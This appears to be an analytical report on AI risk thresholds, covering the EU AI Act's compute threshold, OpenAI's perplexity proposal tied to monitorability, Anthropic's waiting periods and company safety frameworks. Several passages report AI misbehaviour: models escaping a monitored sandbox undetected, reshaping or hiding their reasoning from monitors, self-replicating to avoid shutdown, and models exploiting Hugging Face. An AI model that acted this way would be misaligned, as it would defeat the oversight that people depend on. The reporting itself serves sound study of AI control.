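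President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI handled this better by making the compute threshold depend on the type of data. The reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP for models in general but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The order was rescinded in January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

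### A false positive and a false negative

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so we can check the presumption against the Act's own standard. Suppose a company trained an exact equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B today. At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP it would be well over the line, although it would be more than two years behind the best models. This would be a false positive. The company could contest it, but the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the line, which would count against this one. (People could still misuse the model. It is a false positive only by the standard in the Act.)

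DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is an example of a false negative. Scher and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold, and count it among the near-frontier models of late 2025. It used about a ninth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B but was much better at mathematics, so a regulator who relied on compute would have ranked the two in the wrong order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, is another false negative.

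### Annex XIII: more dimensions, but no formula

The AI Act has a second route for models like R1. Under Article 52, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, the Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Size of the model |
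| Data | Quality or amount, for example in tokens |
| Compute | FLOP, or related measures such as cost, time or energy |
| Modalities | Whether the model handles text, images and so on |
| Capabilities | Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools |
| Reach in business | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| Reach among the public | Number of registered end users |

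The first three overlap heavily, since a dense model's training compute is about six times the product of its parameters and training tokens. The others add much more information. The European Commission states in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. Two models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each could therefore be classified differently if one operates software by itself for thousands of businesses and the other only answers questions for a few researchers.

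The annex's criteria are closer to a safe operating region than anything else in compute regulation, but the annex has no rule for combining them, so a developer can't work out how much autonomy is acceptable at a given reach. This gives the Commission more freedom to respond to an unusual model, but companies lose the predictability that made compute thresholds attractive. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

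Regulators have made little visible use of this freedom. The scientific panel has 60 experts, appointed in June 2026, and its duties include advising on how to classify models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, mentions the first enforcement actions and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. It doesn't mention any designation under Annex XIII or any change to the compute threshold.

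The Commission must update the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

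Which way the threshold should move depends on its aim. It should rise as companies train larger models if it is meant to pick out the most advanced ones, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. The wording of the Act fits the first aim better, because the European Commission interprets high-impact capabilities as a standard that changes with the state of the art. A model can therefore fall below that standard when rivals release better ones, even though it is still just as able to help with a cyber-attack.

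### Compute as a first filter

Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to decide on further safety measures. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the Act's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a shift from the context-specific approach the law began with. This criticism applies much more strongly to a threshold that bans models than to one that only selects them for closer review.

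In an invented example, 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers 40 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^24 covers 70, including all 10. If models above the threshold get a short review, the lower threshold is probably worth it, because 30 more reviews find 2 more dangerous models. If models above the threshold are banned, the lower one bans 60 harmless models instead of 32. The right compute threshold therefore depends on what happens to the models above it, and a threshold that triggers a review can be lower than one that triggers a ban.

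A filter also needs a quick way to exempt harmless models and another way to catch dangerous ones that it misses. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly, and using several thresholds, any of which would trigger scrutiny. One could cover general capability and others particular dangers, such as biological ones. On paper, the AI Act provides ways both to exempt harmless models and to catch missed ones, but catching a small model depends on the Commission noticing it and acting.

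Compute seems defensible as a filter, provided that regulators keep revising the threshold and don't treat models below it as safe. It is not an adequate measure of acceptable risk because it leaves out factors such as how many people can use the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how well the safeguards work.

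## OpenAI's perplexity proposal: one measure with a monitoring condition

A limit on training compute misses the gains from better algorithms, because compute is only one input to a model. Perplexity measures part of the trained model's performance: how well it predicts text it has not seen before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to set common limits on their models. Developers would pass each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring what models do.

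### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score the model, a developer looks up the probability it gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Lower values of either mean that the model predicted the text better.

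Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, so the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

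OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. These are the levels that Pachocki singles out, with perplexities that assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
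| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, productive reasoning in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

These small differences add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 assigns a correct 100-token text about 3 million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later methods, such as reinforcement learning, mainly draw them out. Perplexity also stays useful longer than most benchmarks. The tests that challenged GPT-2 are useless for measuring today's models, whereas researchers can still compare models by how well they predict a text. However, Pachocki also says that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The last row is therefore an extrapolation from a handful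 of observations of past models.

The urgency comes from a possible feedback loop in which better models find better ways to pretrain their successors. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar rush of discoveries could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

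### A region with steps

The proposed rule has two dimensions, perplexity and monitorability. Monitorability is how reliably people or tools can detect what a model is doing and why. Pachocki gives no numbers for the limits, so the ones here are invented.

| Monitoring milestones reached | Lowest log-perplexity allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| First | 0.65 |
| First and second | 0.60 |

On a plot of perplexity against monitorability, the boundary looks like a staircase. The region is coupled because the permitted perplexity depends on how good monitoring is, whereas a single-metric limit would stay at 0.70 regardless of monitoring. Steps, like boxes, are easy to check but crude. A company that narrowly misses the first milestone is still limited to 0.70, while one that narrowly reaches it can go to 0.65.

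The rule would have to specify which model people must be able to monitor. Suppose monitors work well on a model at 0.71, and the developer then trains a successor to 0.66. The same monitors may fail on the successor, and the developer would learn this only after building it. Since perplexity falls gradually during training, the developer could pause at 0.69 and 0.68 to test. But a half-trained model has not yet learned to reason in writing, so the developer would have to put a copy through the later stages of training at each pause. That would be slow and expensive, though much less so than discovering the problem after release.

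### What OpenAI has left open

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, though the 0.68 to 0.70 window is a natural candidate because he expects new abilities to appear there. His only example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it.

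The choice of verifier matters because each developer holds both its model and its test results. An outside body would itself need to run the model, on a text the developer could not have trained on.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed up on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. They also say the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, which leaves room for different conditions later. But they still don't give a value for the threshold, set a milestone or name a verifier.

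Their statement adds the aim of limiting how far AI exceeds people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This limit could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Perplexity doesn't suit that aim well, since a score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show how far ahead of people a model is.

### Equal scores, unequal abilities

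GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, yet the two have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes on the blog thezvi that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. A limit slightly below the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have permitted both.

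Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4 already contained much of the ability that later methods drew out, so perplexity tracks a model's potential. This may be right, but it makes a limit harder to set, because in 2023 nobody knew how much more ability later methods would draw from GPT-4's level of pretraining. The same is true of any model trained to 0.70 now.

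The link between perplexity and particular abilities is uncertain for the same reason. The model that began solving open problems had a lower perplexity than its predecessors, but other parts of OpenAI's training were presumably improving too. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but asks how much of it reflects general improvement over time. OpenAI could test this by giving the same later training to several base models with different perplexities and comparing the results. If the model at 0.76 solved open problems and the one at 0.91 did not, the case for using perplexity as a measure would be much stronger.

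The proposal also faces a mathematical objection. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models. Suppose, for example, that ten questions each have two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it always favours the right answer, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions and 0.1 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.33. Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so a model with slightly lower perplexity may not be more capable.

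Perplexity still has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains from better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining. Pachocki refers to "perplexity and other measurements", and those other measurements could capture the remaining gains if developers included tests of the finished model.

### Comparing models from different companies

Perplexity is an average per token, but companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's into 300, so their log-perplexities are 200/250, or 0.80, and 200/300, or 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would permit one model and forbid the other only because their tokenizers differ.

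*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models on a standard set of text and found that tokenization could change perplexity by up to 21.6%, or roughly 0.2 in log-perplexity. That is more than the gap between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematics problems. The test text was not OpenAI's code, so these figures are only a guide to the scale of the problem.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. Both models in the example then score 0.2 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested a version of this measure (bits per byte) when Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. The base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has about the same log-perplexity. Microsoft could compare the two directly because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to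 the test set.

Most companies have no such access, and a shared measure would require them all to test on the same text. A model trained on code unlike OpenAI's might do badly on OpenAI's sample without being less capable in general. Pachocki acknowledges that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and believes that companies committed to transparency can find fair ways to compare their models.

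A limit would also give companies a reason to want high perplexity, which they normally want to be low, because a high score would let them keep training. A developer could raise its score by leaving out training data similar to the test text, with little effect on the model's other abilities. The verifier would therefore need to use several texts of different kinds and keep some of them secret.

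Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because changes between one company's successive models are already informative. That is a good reason for other companies to publish their figures. Mowshowitz urges Anthropic to do so, although securities law may make this difficult until mid-December, soon after its stock market listing. But comparisons within a company don't help set a common limit, which requires every company to measure the same thing.

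### The floor and the shape of the curve

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero on real code, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Pachocki says nobody knows how low the score can go, and he expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger jumps in ability.

The share of avoidable error that a step removes depends on the floor. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth of it. Evenly spaced limits would therefore permit proportionally larger jumps as models approached the floor. A cautious standard would put its limits closer together as scores fell, but nobody can say how much closer without knowing the floor.

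The graph also shows a steep acceleration in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer fits more text into each token, the average loss per token rises, and GPT-5.2 might be further ahead of GPT-4 in pretraining than the graph shows. OpenAI could address both concerns by scoring the same models per byte on a larger and more varied set of texts.

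### Can anyone measure monitorability?

The region's second dimension, monitorability, also needs a measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. It depends on the monitor as well as the system.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a score for monitors that read a model's reasoning. The score is the share of problem cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. The researchers use three kinds of test. In one, they change something in the task that alters the model's behaviour, and check whether the monitor can detect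 this from the reasoning. The other two test whether the monitor can work out how the model reached its answer, and whether it can tell if the answer has some property, such as a hidden flaw. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* explains that the researchers added a filter when they released test data and code in April 2026, because chance variation dominated some cases.

Researchers can score monitorability, so a milestone might be a score of 0.9 on an agreed set of tests. But the score can depend heavily on the monitor and the information it is given. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked the records of another. The monitor missed 19% of violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result,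 and in other studies reading the reasoning helped. A milestone would therefore have to specify both the monitor and the evidence available to it.

Monitorability also seems to be falling. In May 2026, AISI researchers warned in *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, that the means of overseeing AI could degrade. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

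*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives some of the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed at most 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

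AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

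OpenAI's tests also support this. An OpenAI study with several universities measured how often models could reshape their written reasoning on request. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a range of 0.1 to 15.4% across 13 models. In a later test on reasoning of medium length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but the monitors could also have missed more.

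These results support making monitorability a condition. They also suggest that developers who simply keep training will move towards the perplexity limit and away from the milestone. If nobody finds a better way to monitor models, the first step of the staircase becomes a permanent limit, provided companies keep to it.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes an alternative measure that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in tests. It estimates, from a model's design, how much step-by-step reasoning the model can do without writing it down. As with training compute, developers could calculate this in advance and a model couldn't influence the result. But it measures only what the design makes possible, and a model capable of a lot of unwritten reasoning might not use it for anything harmful.

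### Limiting the pace instead of the level

Anthropic has proposed a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and compared a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. On 30 November, the day of Altman and Brockman's statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days as a general rule.

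Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so how much the wait delays their work depends on how much faster the new model would make them. The table shows two invented cases. In one, the new model would cut the time needed to build its successor from 150 days to 100, and in the other from 200 days to 20.

| Waiting period | Days to build the successor, modest speed-up | Days to build the successor, large speed-up |
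|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| 14 days | 105 | 33 |
| 60 days | 120 | 74 |
| 90 days | 130 | 101 |

With a modest speed-up, the 14-day wait delays development by only 5 days in 100. With a large one, it increases development time by more than half. However fast the models become, a generation can't take less than 14 days unless the previous model can finish the work sooner. The wait therefore has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears, where each model builds the next with little human involvement. It also gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successor.

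Critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control and calculates that the waits would delay this by at most 84 days. That figure assumes no research happens during the waits. At the modest speed-up in the table, six waits would delay it by about 28 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable".

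Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for similar reasons. Both companies say acting alone is costly, and both endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development (Fortune, 2026).

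A waiting period eventually ends, so it can only delay a model, however dangerous the model is. A perplexity limit with a monitoring condition can hold a developer back indefinitely, but it doesn't control how quickly the developer reaches the limit. The two would work better together, because slower progress leaves more time to develop the monitoring required for the next step.

Amodei's plan also limits the level of capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on compute. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Like OpenAI's proposal, the plan sets limits in steps, but a qualified agency would choose the thresholds and they would be legally enforceable. Amodei doesn't propose any values for the thresholds either.

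## The AI-45° Law and company safety frameworks: capability limits that depend on safeguards

OpenAI's perplexity proposal ties one measure of capability to one kind of safeguard, monitoring. Almost two years earlier, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai AI Laboratory had proposed a broader pairing. *Towards AI-45° Law* argued that the capability and safety of AI systems should improve at the same rate. On a chart of safety against capability, equal progress follows a 45-degree line. The "law" is a rule for developers to follow, but Yang, Lu and colleagues think capability has advanced much further than safety.

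Several AI companies apply a similar idea in their safety frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, but in steps rather than along a diagonal. In 2026 OpenAI applied the top step of its framework to a model for the first time.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Yang and colleagues allow some flexibility around the diagonal. They place the red lines below it and to the right, where capability is high and safety is low. These lines mark outcomes that could be catastrophic and irreversible. They take five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists: AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps people develop weapons, carries out cyber-attacks, or deceives.

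A yellow line is an early warning that a system is getting close to a red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while models above it would need more rigorous checks and safety measures.

The paper's chart and text define the yellow line slightly differently. On the chart, a system with better safeguards can be more capable before it reaches the danger zone, whereas in the text the yellow line depends on capability alone. The text's rule is more practical, because a developer has to test a model before it can know how good the safeguards are.

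### Why the diagonal depends on the units

Whether an AI system falls above or below the 45° diagonal depends on the units chosen for safety and capability, just as whether a person's height is greater than their weight depends on the units. For someone who is 170 centimetres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, height is the larger number, but in metres it is only 1.7.

The table gives four AI systems made-up scores out of 100 for capability and safety. A system is below the diagonal if its capability score is higher than its safety score. The last two columns double one scale, so the same test results are scored out of 200.

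| System | Capability | Safety | Original scales | Capability scale doubled | Safety scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | Above | Above | Above |
| B | 40 | 60 | Above | Below | Above |
| C | 60 | 50 | Below | Below | Above |
| D | 80 | 30 | Below | Below | Below |

Systems B and C move to the other side of the line, although the systems themselves have not changed. A developer could therefore stay above the line by choosing a generous safety scale.

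Comparing growth rates doesn't remove the problem. If capability goes from 40 to 80 while safety goes from 20 to 40, both have doubled, but capability has gained 40 points and safety only 20.

One way out is to measure both axes by their effect on the same thing, the level of danger. The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does this. Let h be the hazard that AI of a given capability would pose without any safety knowledge, and let S be the amount of safety knowledge. The hazard that remains is at least h × e^(−S). To keep it at or below a ceiling c, developers need

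S ≥ ln(h/c).

If the unprotected hazard is 10 times the ceiling, S must be at least 2.3. At 100 times it must be at least 4.6, and at 1,000 times at least 6.9. If each generation of AI multiplies the unprotected hazard by ten, the required S therefore rises in a straight line, which a suitable choice of units would put at 45 degrees. If one generation multiplies the hazard by ten and the next by a hundred, the line bends upwards, and increasing S by the same amount as before would no longer be enough.

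In the same model, if research adds at most 2 units of safety knowledge a year, reaching 4.6 from zero takes at least 2.3 years, even if the more capable AI is ready sooner. The exponential form is an assumption, though, and somebody still has to set the ceiling.

### A constant gap can still be unsafe

Even with good units, keeping pace may not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability–control gap:

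gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it.

Control here includes what developers, governments and other institutions can do to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI, so it is much broader than a single model's safety score. According to the paper, neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is a way of thinking about the problem and can't be used to calculate a risk.

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. Control may still be adequate if there was enough margin to begin with. But a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Suppose capability is 60 and control is 40, in arbitrary units, and both rise by 20, so the gap is still 20. If that gap was already too large, society is no safer, and the systems it can't fully control are now more powerful.

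The AI-45° Law therefore requires safety to improve as fast as capability and systems to be close to the diagonal. A developer can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, because a system that starts far below the diagonal will stay far below it if its safety improves only as fast as its capability.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, turned the law into a risk framework in July 2025. Evaluators look at three things for each risk: the environment in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. They then place the model in a zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines the zones as follows:

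| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The evaluators rated models separately in seven areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication, so they didn't need a single score for capability. All the recent models they tested were in the green or yellow zones.

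The laboratory's next major round of tests, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered five of the areas. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Test | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Break into simulated networks | Scores of 0.012 to 0.335, out of 1 |
| Persuasion | Change another model's opinion | Succeeded in 82 to 99% of cases |
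| Persuasion | Change another model's vote | Succeeded in 65 to 94% of cases |
| Malicious code | Avoid adopting harmful code from outside | Attacks succeeded in 82 to 95% of cases |
| Self-replication | Move a service away from a process that keeps shutting it down | Succeeded in 0 to 70% of cases |

The cyber test had 32 environments: 17 with a single known vulnerability, 7 with several machines, 5 that required a chain of attacks, and 3 behind a working firewall for web applications. A model passed a challenge if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but no model completed the hardest chain. Liu and colleagues' table credits three models with beating one of the three firewalls, but they write in the text that no model beat any. If the text is right, the top score falls from 0.335 to about 0.27.

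An assessment based on testing that ended on 31 January 2026 rated the threat from autonomous, high-level cyber-attacks as still low. Such ratings go out of date quickly. Just over six months after the testing ended, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model would be able to attack many well-protected systems by itself.

In the self-replication test, a model ran an online service and had to keep it available while an automated process kept shutting down copies. The solution was to start a separate deployment that the process didn't touch. Mistral Small made new copies every time but never found the solution, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 70% of its runs. The models had been told to keep the service running, so they made copies partly because they were following instructions. All 21 model variants dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

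These results support a second axis. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which some highly capable models respected the limits on copying, while others of comparable ability multiplied out of control. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports a similar spread among models from 15 developers. On one measure of safeguards, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% below 60. A limit on capability alone would miss such differences.

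The results also show why it is hard to put safeguards on an axis. The researchers added a safety reminder to the instructions of agents that might pick up malicious code. The share of successful attacks fell from 95% to 3% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro but stayed at 89% with ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. A framework can't give "safety reminder" a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the model.

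For persuasion, the team trained two small models to resist being persuaded, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62% and 49%. This is useful if AI agents will negotiate with each other. But the training makes only the target safer. The model that poses the risk is the persuader, and it is as persuasive as before, so its position on a chart of capability against safety doesn't change.

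### What SafeWork-R1 shows

Shanghai AI Laboratory also trained a model, SafeWork-R1, with the law in mind. In 2025 the lab reported that SafeWork-R1 scored on average 46.54% higher on safety benchmarks than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without losing general ability. For example, a base score of 60 would become about 88.

Raising one score without lowering the other is a good result for safety training, because developers often worry that safeguards will make a model less useful. It shows that a developer can move a model towards the diagonal, but it does not test the law, because it does not show whether models on the diagonal are safe or models below it are dangerous.

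Testing that would require many models in different positions on the chart and a measure of harm not used to calculate the safety scores. Researchers could, for instance, have a separate team attack each model, or count serious incidents after release. If models below the diagonal failed much more often than equally capable models above it, that would be evidence that the line separates safer models from riskier ones. Researchers would also need to fix the scales beforehand, since otherwise they could move the line to fit the failures.

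### Company frameworks: steps instead of a diagonal

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The basic design pairs a capability level with a set of safeguards.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied capability limits to safeguards. The company could deploy or store a model if it was far enough from the capability thresholds for the standard safeguards, called ASL-2, to be adequate. It could also deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold if the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment was complete. A model past the threshold with only ASL-2 safeguards was outside the safe operating region, but the policy allowed Anthropic to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" with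 interim measures until ASL-3 was ready.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way.

| Framework | Capability | Safeguards |
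|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Past a capability threshold | ASL-3 security and deployment measures |
| OpenAI | High | In place before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical | In place during development too |
| Google DeepMind | At a critical capability level | Security and deployment measures for that level |

Steps avoid the problem with units. The framework pairs an ability with a list of measures, so nobody has to decide how many points of safety offset a point of capability. But somebody has to judge whether a model has the ability and whether the measures are good enough.

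### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of how this works. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

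| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Kept many tasks paused while moving them to safer systems |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released the model with stronger protections |

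OpenAI applied the stricter rules as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the higher level, 25 days before it was confident of this. That was the right choice, because waiting until it was confident would have meant developing Astra under the weaker rules for those 25 days.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

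OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was responding both to the results for Astra and to an incident in which other OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the capability threshold was not the only cause.

The safeguards were the weak point. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. So it had specified in advance which capabilities would make Astra count as Critical, but it seems to have decided much of what it would require as safeguards only once the model existed. A company with a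 finished model and strong competitors has a clear incentive to conclude that the safeguards it can build in a month are sufficient.

The safeguards may well have been sufficient, but an outsider can check only that OpenAI added them, not whether they were enough. For release, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm", without giving a number, and the same critic complained that it doesn't specify the level of assurance.

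*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor. The company therefore had to rely more on isolation, restricted access and other kinds of monitoring.

The model's uses changed soon after the release decision. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A safeguard that works when people request one task at a time may not work for an agent that runs continuously, so a release decision needs to be reviewed when the product changes.

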